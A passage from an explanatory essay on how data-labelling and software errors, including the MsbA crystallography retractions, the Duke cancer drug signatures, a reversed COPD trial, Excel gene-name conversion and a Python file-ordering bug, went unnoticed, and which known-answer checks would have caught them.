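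These scores measure how well the parts of an analysis agree with one another, so a consistent mirror image scores as well as the true structure. Jeffrey also used the reversed phases to look for the heavy atoms again, and they appeared at their mirrored positions. A second set of programs gave the same result.

The maps did differ. At 1.8 Å, the reversed data gave a sharp map that fitted only D-amino acids, the mirror images of the L-amino acids that make up natural proteins. At 3.8 Å, the map was less clear, but Jeffrey could still see which way the protein's helices turned. Helices are corkscrew-shaped stretches of the chain and are normally right-handed in natural proteins. When he recalculated the S2P map at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA study, the direction became very difficult to make out. One turn of a helix is only 5.4 Å long, so at that resolution the helix looks much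 like a smooth rod.

Low resolution is therefore a better excuse for the first paper than for the later ones. The second MsbA paper and both EmrE papers reported resolutions of 3.7 or 3.8 Å, about the same as Jeffrey's S2P data, though the comparison is not exact because a map's clarity also depends on how accurate the phases are. Chang's group published the corrected EmrE structures in 2007 at stated resolutions of only 4.0 and 4.2 Å. Jeffrey thinks the earlier wrong structures also influenced how the group read the later maps, but he still finds it hard to understand how the error persisted through five papers.

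### Which control would have exposed the swap

The simplest known-answer check is to run the pair in the table above through the converter. For intensities of 10,000 and 8,100, the difference should be +10, but the faulty program would have given −10. The expected answer comes from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the program. The two intensities must be different, since a pair of 10,000s gives 100 and 100 even if the program swaps them. The tester must also check the sign of the difference, because its size is 10 either way.

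This check starts at the converter, so it would miss a swap that happened earlier. John, another contributor to the CCP4 list, described a case in which staff at an X-ray facility had changed the detector and forgotten to load the file describing its geometry. This swapped the partners in each pair of his data before any conversion. His student built a model that followed the map, but the model then failed a routine geometry check because its helices turned the wrong way. After they swapped the partners back, everything worked.

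A laboratory can also check the detector by using a positive control that starts with a crystal. The laboratory chooses a protein that has a known structure and gives sharp data, measures it on the same instrument and runs the results through the whole pipeline, including any in-house programs. The map should show right-handed helices and L-amino acids. Jeffrey's test on MC159 is good evidence that this control would have exposed the fault. He had to imitate the faulty program because its source code was unavailable, but the retraction had described exactly how the program swapped the pairs.

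The control must also get its phases from anomalous differences, as the MsbA study did. Crystallographers often use molecular replacement instead, starting from the known structure of a similar protein. That method does not depend on the signs of the anomalous differences, so a control solved this way would pass even with the faulty converter in place. Jeffrey solved S2P by molecular replacement using its mirror image as the starting model, and the statistics were essentially the same as with the correct model.

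A control run at the study's own resolution of 4.5 Å could miss the error, because an analyst who looked at the helices and the quality scores could easily pass a mirror-image map. The known input would enter before the fault, and the fault would change the map, but too little to notice at that resolution. Overlaying the known structure on the map would be a stricter test. The helices pack together differently in a protein and its mirror image, and this difference should still be visible when the turns of each helix are not. Jeffrey does not report trying this at 4.5 Å, though it is reasonable to expect it to work.

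### A known domain that did not help

MsbA's ATPase domain breaks down ATP, the cell's fuel, to power the pump. It resembles the same domain in HisP, a protein whose structure other researchers had published in 1998. A badly wrong MsbA structure ought to match HisP poorly in this domain.

Jeffrey made this comparison for two of the retracted structures, one from *E. coli* and one from *Salmonella*, and for their corrected versions. He counted how many atoms along the protein chain he could match with HisP and measured the typical distance between the matched atoms. More matched atoms and a smaller distance mean a better match.

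| Source of MsbA | Retracted structure | Corrected structure |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 44 atoms, 1.6 Å apart | 90 atoms, 1.5 Å apart |
| *Salmonella* | 195 atoms, 1.3 Å apart | 176 atoms, 1.5 Å apart |

For *E. coli* the corrected structure matches HisP better, but for *Salmonella* the retracted one does, so the comparison could not reliably distinguish a correct structure from a wrong one. Jeffrey suggests the result may be biased, because researchers already knew before building the models that the two proteins had similar sequences. If Chang's group used HisP as a guide when building that part of MsbA, a good match would show only that they had followed it, and would not be an independent check.

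### How the refinement hid the misfit

After building a model into the map, crystallographers refine it, which means adjusting the positions of the atoms until the amplitudes calculated from the model are as close as possible to the measured ones. The R factor summarises the remaining disagreement:

R = (sum of the differences between measured and calculated amplitudes, ignoring sign) / (sum of the measured amplitudes)

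For example, if the measured amplitudes are 100 and 90 and the model gives 80 and 100, R is (20 + 10) / 190, or about 16%. An analyst can always lower R by making the model more flexible, so crystallographers set aside some reflections, the test set, and never use them to adjust the model. The R factor for the test set, called the free R factor, should improve only if the model does.

Neither number can show that a structure is a mirror image, because a protein and its mirror image give the same amplitudes apart from small anomalous differences. If Chang's group had built left-handed helices from D-amino acids, the R factors could have been as good as those of the true structure. Instead they built normal right-handed helices into a map of left-handed ones, and gaps in the map led them to connect the helices in the wrong order. Almost every atom was in the wrong place, which the free R factor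 could detect.

The first MsbA model had a free R factor of 45%. In December 2007, free R factors for structures in the Protein Data Bank (the public archive) with resolutions between 4.0 and 4.5 Å averaged 33% and ranged from 22% to 45%. Jeffrey says that a value at the top of the range should have been a warning.

Chang's group blamed the model's poor fit on disorder in the crystal. To allow for it, they replaced the single model with 16 copies that could move separately, and refined them together. This lowered the R factor from 38% to 27% and the free R factor from 45% to 38%, but it gave the model 16 times as many adjustable values for the same number of measurements. The gap between the two R factors grew from 7 to 11 percentage points, a typical sign of overfitting. The extra copies improved the fit by compensating for errors in the structure, which the group mistook for disorder.

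The way they chose the test set probably also made the free R factor misleadingly low. The first crystal contained eight nearly identical copies of MsbA in each repeating unit, and such repetition makes some reflections closely related to others. A randomly chosen test set will contain many reflections closely related to ones used in the refinement, so the test is no longer independent. Choosing whole groups of reflections with similar resolution for the test set reduces the problem. Jeffrey says the size of this bias is hard to estimate.

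For at least three of the later structures, the group also left out weak reflections, those with amplitudes less than twice their estimated error. In the corrected *E. coli* structure, leaving out the weak reflections reduced the share of possible reflections in use from 97% to 65%. It also lowered the R factor from 28% to 24% and the free R factor from 31% to 28%, without making the model any more accurate.

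The final free R factors were of little use for distinguishing correct structures from incorrect ones. The table gives them for the four structures that Jeffrey could compare with a corrected version, followed by the difference between the free and ordinary R factors in percentage points.

| Structure | Retracted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli* | 38% (gap 11) | 31% (gap 3) |
| MsbA from *Salmonella* | 33% (gap 5) | 36% (gap 2) |
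| EmrE with a bound molecule | 35% (gap 7) | 36% (gap 3) |
| EmrE alone | 35% (gap 3) | 36% (gap 2) |

In three of the four cases, the wrong structure has the better free R factor. The gap between the free and working R factors is a somewhat better guide because it is larger for the wrong structure in all four cases, but for EmrE alone the difference is a single percentage point. The comparison is rough because the retracted and corrected versions also differ in resolution and in which reflections they include.

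### Checks on the map and the data

Comparing the model directly with the original map would have made the misfit easier to see. In the message that John was answering, the crystallographer Bernhard Rupp pointed out that the helices in one of the retracted models were right-handed. The geometry check that had saved John's student would therefore have found nothing wrong with them. Rupp expected a very poor result from a different statistic, which measures how well each part of a model fits the map around it. Jeffrey agrees that the group neglected this fit, and adds that it is harder to present in a paper than a single number like the free R factor.

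Both cases began with the same fault. John's student built the helices left-handed, as they appeared in the map, so comparing them with the known right-handed form could still reveal the error. Chang's group had already used the known handedness to build its model, so checking the model's handedness could only confirm what the group had put in.

Terwilliger, who develops crystallography software at Los Alamos, recommended checking for this kind of influence by leaving part of the model out of the calculation and seeing whether that part still appears in the map. He also wanted journals and archives to require the anomalous data, which others could have used to find the problem and perhaps correct it. For some of the structures, the group had deposited only one atom per amino acid, and Jeffrey notes that they did the same for corrected structures.

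*The science is in the data* describes another faulty structure, from a 2015 study that reported two different human proteins bound together, at a resolution of 3.4 Å. Two outside researchers noticed that the refinement statistics were exceptionally poor and knew that one of the proteins tends to pair with itself. They downloaded the data from the archive and found that two copies of that protein fitted much better. The original team later deposited a corrected structure. The researchers could catch this error because the published statistics still looked bad, whereas those for MsbA and EmrE had become acceptable by the time of publication.

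### How a related protein exposed the error

Some researchers doubted the MsbA structure from the beginning. MsbA belongs to a large family of pumps called ABC transporters, and biochemical experiments on its relatives suggested a different shape. Christopher Higgins, who studied these pumps in London, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". In 2003, Stephan reported in *A Tale of Two Transporters* that the first detailed structures of ABC transporters did not agree with each other. Kaspar Locher, a structural biologist in Zurich, told Gawrylewski that the MsbA structure had come as a surprise, although he called it an impressive achievement.

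In September 2006 Locher and his colleague Roger Dawson published the structure of Sav1866, a close relative of MsbA from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The RCSB PDB entry, *Multidrug ABC transporter SAV1866*, gives a resolution of 3.0 Å and a free R factor of 27.2%. The Sav1866 structure differed greatly from Chang's MsbA structure. According to the *Science* report that Dima quoted, Chang read the paper and quickly traced the problem to the conversion program.

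Sav1866 was an independent check on MsbA because Dawson and Locher had studied a different protein and used their own data. Chang's later papers had used the same faulty program as the first MsbA paper, so their agreement with its structure was no more reassuring than OPERA's second neutrino measurement, made with the same loose connection. Two related proteins can have different shapes, so the disagreement with Sav1866 did not by itself prove that the MsbA structure was wrong. But Sav1866 also fitted the biochemical evidence, as the structural biologist Petsko (2007) stressed in *And the second shall be first*, and the MsbA structures did not.

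Petsko argues that consistency with what biologists already know about a molecule is the only reliable test of its structure. That test would have correctly rejected the structure in 2001. But the comparison with HisP shows that a wrong structure can agree with earlier knowledge in places, and a correct one may disagree with it because it reveals something new. Five years of conflicting biochemical experiments also gave no hint that the mistake was in the converter, although checking a single pair of numbers would have revealed it.

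The delay hurt other laboratories. Petsko reports that some scientists could not publish results that contradicted the MsbA structures, and he knew of at least one whose grant application failed for that reason. Papers beyond these five may also have been affected. The program may have come from another laboratory, and Dima asked whether that laboratory had published structures with it too.

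## Checking that labels stay with the right data: cancer drug signatures, a lung-disease trial and gene names

Each number in a dataset needs labels to be interpreted, such as the name of the gene, patient or treatment group. Programs often keep the labels in one table and the numbers in another and match them by position, so that the tenth label goes with the tenth row of numbers. If one table gains or loses a row, every number after that point gets the label from an adjacent row. If an analyst mixes up the codes for two groups, each group's results are attributed to the other. The numbers are still correct, so their range and average look normal.

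The program that ruined the MsbA structures stored each amplitude under its partner's label. Similar labelling mistakes affected cancer tests developed at Duke University, a trial of a support programme for patients with lung disease, and thousands of published gene lists.

### The Duke drug signatures

A chemotherapy drug helps only some patients, and doctors often cannot tell in advance who will benefit. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict this. They used cell lines, which are tumour cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. The US government tests cancer drugs on a standard panel of 60 cell lines and publishes the results.

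The method had three steps:

1. For a given drug, choose the cell lines that are most sensitive to it and those that are most resistant.
2. Find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups. These genes are the drug's *signature*.
3. Measure the same genes in a patient's tumour, and predict the patient's response from the group that the tumour resembles.

By August 2009 other papers had cited the work 212 times, and doctors were using signatures to choose treatments in clinical trials. Baggerly and Coombes, two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, had looked into the method because their colleagues wanted to use it. Their paper *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009) describes their attempt to reproduce the results and what they found.

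### A gene list shifted by one row

In 2007 the Duke group published a 45-probe signature for the drug cisplatin. Each probe is a spot on a chip that measures the activity of one gene. Baggerly and Coombes plotted the original measurements for these probes in 30 cell lines as a heat map, a grid in which colour represents activity. A signature should split the cell lines into two groups, but the heat map showed hardly any pattern.

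They knew that several of the group's earlier gene lists were off by one row, so they replaced each probe with the one in the next row, and a clear split appeared. Where the published list named the probe in row 97, for example, the analysis had used the one in row 98.

Baggerly and Coombes still had to work out which cell lines the Duke group had compared. From the new heat map, they guessed that 10 were resistant and 7 sensitive. They ran the Duke group's software on this guess, and 30 of the resulting probes matched the shifted list. Each of the 30 cell lines could be resistant, sensitive or unused, so there were 60 ways to change the status of a single line. They tried all 60, kept the best and repeated. Dropping one cell line raised the number of matches to 36, and dropping another raised it to 41. The software then produced exactly the heat map that the Duke group had published.

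The four probes that still did not match were for ERCC1, ERCC4 and FANCM, genes linked to DNA repair. The Duke group had pointed to ERCC1 and ERCC4 as a sign that the signature made biological sense, because cells that repair DNA well can resist cisplatin. But the software had not selected these genes, and two of the four probes were not on the type of chip that produced the data, which a one-row shift cannot explain.

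### Testing for a shift with a planted gene

Gene names can shift by one row relative to the measurements when the file of names has a heading and the file of measurements does not. An analyst can test for this by adding an invented gene whose behaviour is known in advance. In this example, the gene TEST is very active in sensitive cell lines and almost inactive in resistant ones, while the other genes do not differ between the two groups.

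| Row | True name | Activity in sensitive lines | Activity in resistant lines | Name after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gene A | 5 | 5 | (heading) |
| 2 | Gene B | 4 | 4 | Gene A |
| 3 | TEST | 10 | 1 | Gene B |
| 4 | Gene C | 6 | 6 | TEST |

The program should report TEST, the invented gene, as the gene that differs most. After the shift it reports Gene B, which the analyst knows is wrong. The analyst has to add TEST to the original data, before the program separates the names from the measurements.

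A real gene also works if its behaviour is well established. For example, in ordinary tissue, genes on the Y chromosome are active in men and not in women. They are less dependable in cancer research because tumour cells often lose the Y chromosome. The neighbouring rows must also behave differently from the chosen gene, or the check could miss labels that have shifted by a row. This can be a problem on some chips, where several consecutive probes measure the same gene.

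An even quicker check is to look up a few genes from the finished list in the original measurements. Baggerly and Coombes did this with their first heat map, and the published cisplatin list failed the check. This is direct evidence that the check works, because they ran it on the faulty result itself.

A shift is harder to spot in a column with only a few possible labels. In *The tale of a transposition error*, Hibbs (2026) describes a table of cancer trials in which he had matched every trial with the location of a trial two rows away. Two months after publication, he was looking for examples to show students when he noticed that a trial marked as based in the UK or US listed only locations in China. The error affected a secondary analysis and did not change its interpretation.

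Suppose half the trials in such a table are British or American and the order is random. After a shift, about half the labels are wrong, so an analyst who looks up five trials has a 97% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If nine in ten trials have the same label, a shift makes only 18% of the labels wrong (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the analyst needs to look up 16 for a 95% chance. A column of unique names is better to check because a shift makes every name wrong.

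### Reversed "sensitive" and "resistant" labels

The Duke group's signature for another drug, pemetrexed, had the same one-row shift. After correcting it, Baggerly and Coombes matched all 85 probes, but the public test results showed that the cell lines labeled "sensitive" were the resistant ones. They then compared 12 sources on the signatures for ten drugs. For every drug with more than one source, the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels switched at least once.

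The reversal was easiest to see for doxorubicin, also called adriamycin. One of the 12 cell lines labelled "sensitive" was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant", so anyone who looked up that line's label would have known something was wrong. Outsiders could not look it up directly because the columns in the Duke file had no names. Baggerly and Coombes had to identify the cell lines by comparing the file with public measurements until all 8,958 rows matched. The Duke group knew which cell lines they had used and could have done the check in seconds.

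One known cell line is enough to expose a complete reversal, but partial mislabelling is harder to find. The Duke group tested the doxorubicin signature on samples from 122 leukaemia patients and reported that 23 were sensitive and 99 resistant. The data they cited came from another laboratory, which had classed 94 as sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 as resistant. The counts were nearly inverted, which suggested that someone had reversed the labels. Potti and Nevins replied that the labels were accurate.

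A list of samples that the Duke group released in 2008 had 95 entries but only 80 different samples, and six of those samples were labeled both sensitive and resistant. At least 29 of the 80 were labeled resistant but were sensitive by the original laboratory's rules. Looking up one random sample in the original study would have had a 36% chance of finding one of these errors, and looking up five would have had about a 90% chance. Searching the list for samples with both labels would have been even easier, because it needs no outside information.

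### Why accuracy can stay high when labels are reversed

An accuracy score compares predictions with recorded outcomes. If both have their labels reversed, they still agree with each other.

Suppose a drug would help 50 of 100 patients. A signature correctly identifies 40 of the 50 who would benefit and 40 of the 50 who would not, so its accuracy is 80%. Doctors give the drug to the 50 patients the signature classes as sensitive. The table shows the result when somebody reverses the labels on the cell lines used to build the signature, on the patient records used to test it, or on both.

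| Reversed labels | Measured accuracy | Patients helped, out of 50 treated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40 |
| Cell lines only | 20% | 10 |
| Patient records only | 20% | 40 |
| Both | 80% | 10 |

When the labels in both sets are reversed, the accuracy is as high as with correct labels, but the drug cannot help most of the patients who get it.

An accuracy of 20% is far worse than guessing, so an analyst should suspect reversed labels. But switching the labels on either the cell lines or the patient records raises accuracy to 80%. If the cell-line labels are wrong and the analyst switches the patient labels instead, the score improves but doctors still treat the wrong patients. The analyst can tell which set to switch only by checking a record, such as NCI/ADR-RES, whose correct label is known from another source.

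Reversed labels in the Duke work explain how a good score could persist, but not how the good scores arose. When Baggerly and Coombes followed the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance. They also found that the doxorubicin labels were reversed in a 2006 heat map and correct in a 2008 one. The predictions in both papers looked better than chance, even though a signature that works with the labels one way round should fail when they are switched.

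A 2007 breast cancer study reported an AUC of 0.943 for predicting response to the drug cyclophosphamide. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who responds scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. When Baggerly and Coombes tried to reproduce the predictions, the closest they could get was 0.348. Reversing the labels would raise that only to 1 − 0.348 = 0.652, so a reversal alone cannot explain the difference.

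Cyclophosphamide could have served as a negative control. It has no direct effect on cells in a dish because the body must first convert it into its active form. The public test results therefore showed no difference between the cell lines, so there were no sensitive and resistant groups to build a signature from. An excellent prediction for this drug should have been a warning. The cell lines listed for cyclophosphamide were ones the group had also used for pemetrexed.

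### The clinical trials and the misconduct finding

Baggerly and Coombes wanted much stronger evidence before doctors used the signatures to choose treatments. One trial was using the cisplatin signature to assign lung cancer patients to a combination containing either cisplatin or pemetrexed. They argued that if the method worked, the reversed pemetrexed labels could put patients at risk because the guidance would be backwards, and that if it didn't work, doctors would learn very little from the trial.

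In late 2009, Duke suspended three trials based on the signatures. It restarted them in early 2010 after an outside review, then closed them for good later that year. The group retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011.

In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by including false data in published papers, a manuscript and a grant application. He neither admitted nor denied the findings. The one-row shift is a separate matter, because it is a common indexing mistake and nobody benefits from publishing the wrong gene names. In 2009 Baggerly and Coombes had attributed the problems to simple errors and poor documentation. Looking up a known sample can show that its label is wrong, but not whether someone changed it on purpose.

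### A lung-disease trial with its groups reversed

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a long-term lung disease that makes breathing difficult and often puts people in hospital. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested a three-month programme in which specially trained nurses helped patients and their families manage the disease. They randomly assigned 120 patients to the programme and 120 to usual care, and followed them for six months.

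The medical journal JAMA published the results in November 2018. Johns Hopkins Medicine announced in a news release, *Study* (2018), that patients in the programme had returned to hospital half as often as the others. In October 2019 JAMA retracted the paper and replaced it with a corrected version. Aboumatar, Naqibuddin and colleagues (2019) now reported in *Effect of a Hospital-Initiated Program* that patients in the programme had returned about twice as often as the others.

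| Result after six months | Programme, 2018 | Usual care, 2018 | Programme, corrected | Usual care, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays and emergency visits for COPD, per patient | 0.72 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Change in quality-of-life score (an increase is worse) | −1.53 | +5.44 | +2.81 | −2.69 |

The corrected difference of 0.68 visits per patient has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 1.15 (p = 0.004), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The corrected quality-of-life scores do not differ significantly between the groups. They are also not just the original scores with the groups swapped, so the new analysis must have changed something besides the group labels.

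While preparing the data, the team changed the codes for the two groups from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1, and assigned the new codes the wrong way round. Baggerly and Coombes had warned in 2009 that such mix-ups are easy to make with 0 and 1, and recommended using names instead. The label "usual care" might look odd beside a record of visits from the programme's nurse, whereas a "1" would look normal in either group.

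The usual warning signs were missing. Swapping the labels on two groups reverses the direction of a difference but doesn't change its size or p-value. Both groups had 120 patients, so counting them would not have revealed the swap. Because the team had assigned patients at random, the groups were also similar before treatment, with average quality-of-life scores of 62.3 and 63.6. The result was also the one the researchers had hoped for, and Ferman and Finamor found that people are less likely to notice a coding error when it gives the expected answer.

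The wrong result went uncorrected for almost a year. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises new research for doctors, had reported the 2018 findings and later had to tell its readers that the programme appeared to do harm.

### Checking the groups in a trial

The easiest check is to compare a few patients' groups in the final dataset with the original randomisation record. That record predates the recoding, so the mistake could not have affected it. If the two groups were completely swapped, checking one patient is enough to reveal the error.

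Another option is to compare the groups on something the treatment is certain to change. Yelland, Lange and colleagues recommend this for clinical trials in *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (2025), and note that it will also expose coding errors in the analysis. In a trial of iron supplements, for example, the treated group should have more ferritin, a protein in the blood that reflects the body's iron stores.

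The COPD team could have checked its group codes against records of contact with the programme's nurses. Patients in the programme had an average of 6.1 calls or home visits after leaving hospital. With the codes reversed, the data would have shown that average under usual care and no contacts in the programme. This result is calculated, since no one has run the check, and it assumes that the nurses recorded their contacts by patient and not by group code. The check should count only contacts with the programme's own nurses, because usual care also included 30 days of support.

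Each check can find errors that the other would miss. Yelland and colleagues know of a trial in which someone swapped the labels on the treatment and the control product, so every participant got the wrong one. The randomisation record would still have matched the final dataset, but a blood test like the one for ferritin could have exposed the mistake.

Sometimes only part of each group is swapped. Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted* (2024) reports on a trial in which 109 people who belonged in the nicotine-replacement group were counted in the e-cigarette group, and 109 who belonged in the e-cigarette group were counted in the nicotine-replacement group. The group totals were therefore still right. The researchers found the mistake when they began a second analysis, and correcting it changed the main results.

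Averages are a poor way to detect a partial swap. If 12 of the 120 patients in each COPD group had changed places, the average number of nurse contacts would have been about 5.5 and 0.6 instead of 6.1 and 0, which looks fairly normal. A list of individual patients would be more useful because it would show 12 people listed under usual care with recorded calls from a programme that usual-care patients did not join.

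Swapped labels can affect patients while a trial is still running. Yelland and colleagues describe REMAP-CAP, a trial that gives new patients a greater chance of receiving whichever treatment is doing better. A programming error put 28 patients in the wrong groups when the computer calculated these chances, so more patients received the worse treatment.

### Gene names that turn into dates

Some genes have symbols that look like dates. When someone opens a list of genes in Microsoft Excel, it can change MARCH1 to 1-Mar and SEPT1 to 1-Sep without warning. Excel stores dates as a count of days from the start of 1900, so formatting the column as numbers then turns the symbol into a five-digit number. A MARCH1 typed in 2016 would become 42430.

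Researchers have searched the files attached to published papers for such errors. The first large survey, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, appeared in 2016. In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues repeated the search on a larger scale to see whether publicity had made the errors less common. *Gene Updater*, which introduces a tool for repairing the names, includes a small sample from June 2022.

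| Source | Where they looked | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* | Papers with Excel gene lists in 18 journals, 2005–2015 | 704 of 3,597 (19.6%) |
| Abeysooriya and colleagues | Open-access genomics papers with Excel gene lists, 2014–2020 | 3,436 of 11,117 (30.9%) |
| *Gene Updater* | Files with gene names from selected journals, June 2022 | 28 of 81 (34.6%) |

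These figures do not show that the problem was growing, because Abeysooriya and colleagues searched more journals than the first survey and also looked for five-digit numbers, which made up about 16% of the errors in a subset of files. Within their survey, the yearly share stayed between 28% and 33%. The 2022 sample is small and counts files rather than papers. There is also no sign of improvement after 2016.

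Some scientists argue that these errors have little effect on a paper's conclusions, and they are probably right about most of the papers, since the errors are in supplementary files and usually affect a few names in a long list. The greater risk is to people who reuse the list. The genes MARCH1 and MARC1 can turn into the same date, and nobody can tell from the date alone which gene it was. The repair tool could fix 22 of the 28 faulty files in the 2022 sample. The other six contained ambiguous dates like this and had no second identifier, such as a description of the gene.

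### Changes to gene names and spreadsheet software

In 2020 the committee that names human genes announced new symbols for the ones Excel was most likely to convert to dates. MARCH1 became MARCHF1, and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. Old files still contain the old symbols, and the change did not cover every species. When Abeysooriya and colleagues put the gene names of hundreds of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms into Excel, it converted 1,544 names to dates.

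The computer's language setting also affects which gene names turn into dates. The same researchers found that AGO2 had become a date in August, probably because August is *agosto* in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. A Finnish setting had apparently turned TAMM41 into a date in January, which is *tammikuu* in Finnish.

In October 2023, after all three surveys, Microsoft added a setting that turns off the conversion. It is in Excel's data options on Windows and Mac, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Gizmodo's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023) reports that one checkbox covers runs of letters and numbers, such as MARCH1. But users have to change the setting themselves, and it does not cover everything. Microsoft's help page *Stop automatically changing numbers to dates* says that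 users cannot stop Excel from changing an entry such as 12/2 to 2-Dec, and advises them to format the cells as text first.

### A round trip for gene names

Researchers can test a spreadsheet program by saving a list of gene names as a text file, opening it in the program, saving it again and comparing the result with the original. Abeysooriya and colleagues ran a similar test on four programs. Excel and Google Sheets converted gene names to dates whether the team opened a file, pasted the names or typed them in. LibreOffice and Gnumeric did not change the names. Formatting the cells as plain text before pasting or typing prevented the conversion in Excel and Google Sheets.

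The test works only if it includes gene names that can turn into dates. Only 1,325 of the 5.3 million vertebrate gene names that the researchers tried did so, or about one in 4,000. A test with 100 random names would therefore have only a 2.5% chance of including a vulnerable one, and would almost always pass even if the program converts such names. Testing a single name known to be vulnerable, such as SEPT1, is much better. The tester should also use the same computer settings and import method as the real analysis.

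Abeysooriya and colleagues suggest checking an existing file by sorting the gene names in ascending order, which brings any dates and numbers to the top. It is safest to do this on a copy, because sorting the name column alone would separate the genes from their measurements. Baggerly and Coombes list this mistake among the common causes of mixed-up labels.

A round trip that compares only the names would not detect such a mix-up, because every name could come back intact but next to the wrong number. The test file should therefore give each gene a different number, so that the tester can check that each name still has the right one.

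## Checking software on samples whose result is known: a chemistry script and an ancient African genome

Excel may turn a gene name into a date on one computer but not on another with a different language setting. Research software can likewise give different results on another operating system, after an update, or when the user forgets a step between two programs. Mistakes like these affected a script that chemists use to identify molecules and a study of the first complete genome of an ancient African. In both cases the original data were correct.

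### Identifying a molecule from its chemical shifts

Chemists often work out the structure of a molecule with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. They put a sample in a strong magnet and measure the radio frequencies its atoms absorb. An atom's frequency depends slightly on its neighbours in the molecule, and chemists express this as a *chemical shift*, in parts per million (ppm). If several structures are possible, they calculate the shifts each would produce and choose the one that best fits the measurements.

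Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa was using this method on cyanobacterial compounds that might lead to new drugs. According to Chemistry World, each compound had eight possible three-dimensional arrangements that are hard to tell apart by NMR.

The calculation has to allow for a molecule's flexibility. Most molecules switch rapidly between several shapes, known as conformers, and the measured shift is an average over all of them. Conformers with low energy are more common, so they count for more:

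weight = e^(−ΔG/RT)

Here ΔG is the conformer's energy above that of the lowest-energy conformer, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At 25 °C, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so a conformer 0.41 kilocalories per mole above the lowest one is half as common.

In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to the method in *Nature Protocols*, along with Python scripts that do the averaging.

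### Pairing files by their position in a list

Another program first produces two files for each conformer, one containing its energy and the other its chemical shifts. The averaging script, Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py* (2013), combines them in five steps:

1. Get a list of all the output files in the folder.
2. Split it into a list of energy files and a list of shift files, without changing the order.
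3. Calculate each conformer's weight from its energy.
4. Apply the first weight to the shifts in the first shift file, the second weight to the second file, and so on.
5. Add up the weighted shifts for each atom.

Step 4 works only if both lists have the conformers in the same order. The script gets its list from Python's glob function, which returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies them. Windows 10 supplies them sorted by name, so the pairs are correct, but Linux can supply them in almost any order. The script may then apply one conformer's weight to another conformer's shifts.

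In this invented example, the energy files arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and the shift files in the order 3, 1, 2.

| Conformer | Extra energy (kcal/mol) | Weight as a share of the total | Its own shift (ppm) | Shift the script uses (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 30% | 42 | 40 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 10% | 45 | 42 |

- Correct average: 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 42 + 0.1 × 45 = 41.1 ppm.
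- Average with the wrong pairs: 0.6 × 45 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 42 = 43.2 ppm.

The average falls between the lowest and highest shifts no matter how the files are paired, so it always looks reasonable. The output doesn't reveal a wrong pairing either, because the script's detailed table names each energy file but not the shift file paired with it, and the script ends with a message that the weighting succeeded. The script reads the conformer's number from every file name but never uses the numbers to match the files.

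### Different answers on different computers

In 2019 Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at Hawaiʻi, tried to verify the Williams group's calculations and got different values. His adviser Rui Sun said in University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019) that they were surprised, because the results should depend only on the chemistry. The team then compared four operating systems. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the results for the same input files:

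| Operating system | Calculated shift |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 (a version of Linux) | 172.4 |

The largest error is 0.8, or about 0.5%. That is small, but chemists use the method to choose between structures whose shifts are also very close. Suppose the measured shift is 173.0 and a rival structure has a calculated shift of 172.5. The correct value of 173.2 is closer to the measurement than the rival's, but the value calculated on Ubuntu, 172.4, is further away, so the chemist would favour the wrong structure. Chemists compare many atoms, so an error in one matters less, but a wrong pairing can affect every atom in the molecule.

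Bhandari Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019) reported the fault in *Characterization of Leptazolines A–D*, their paper on the cyanobacteria compounds. They warned that it could lead to wrong conclusions, and that outsiders cannot easily tell which papers it affected because chemists rarely state their operating system. Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies* (2019) reports that 158 studies had cited the 2014 guide. Probably far fewer were directly affected, because some authors cited the guide without using the script, as the chemist Rob Keyzers told Vice his group had done, and others ran it on systems that sort the files.

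### Why the example files did not expose the fault

The 2014 scripts came with example files, so the authors had a known-answer check. In a debate on Python's bug tracker, the developer Smith (2019) defended the authors against the charge of carelessness, pointing out that they had tested their code thoroughly and shown that it gave correct results on their own system. Willoughby said that the operating system handled the sorting at the time.

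The example files passed through the faulty step, but the fault does not change the output on a computer that sorts files. Adding more example molecules would not have helped, because their files would also have arrived in the right order. The test needed to be run on a computer that does not sort files, or at least with the files in a different order.

A chemist who ran the examples on Linux could have found the problem only by comparing the numbers with the expected ones. Anyone who relied on the success message would have concluded that the script worked.

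Python's documentation may have added to the confusion. Until 2016 it described glob as following the rules of the Unix shell, a command-line program that, unlike glob, sorts file names, according to Launchpad's *CVE 2019-17514*. There are no reports that the chemists relied on this description.

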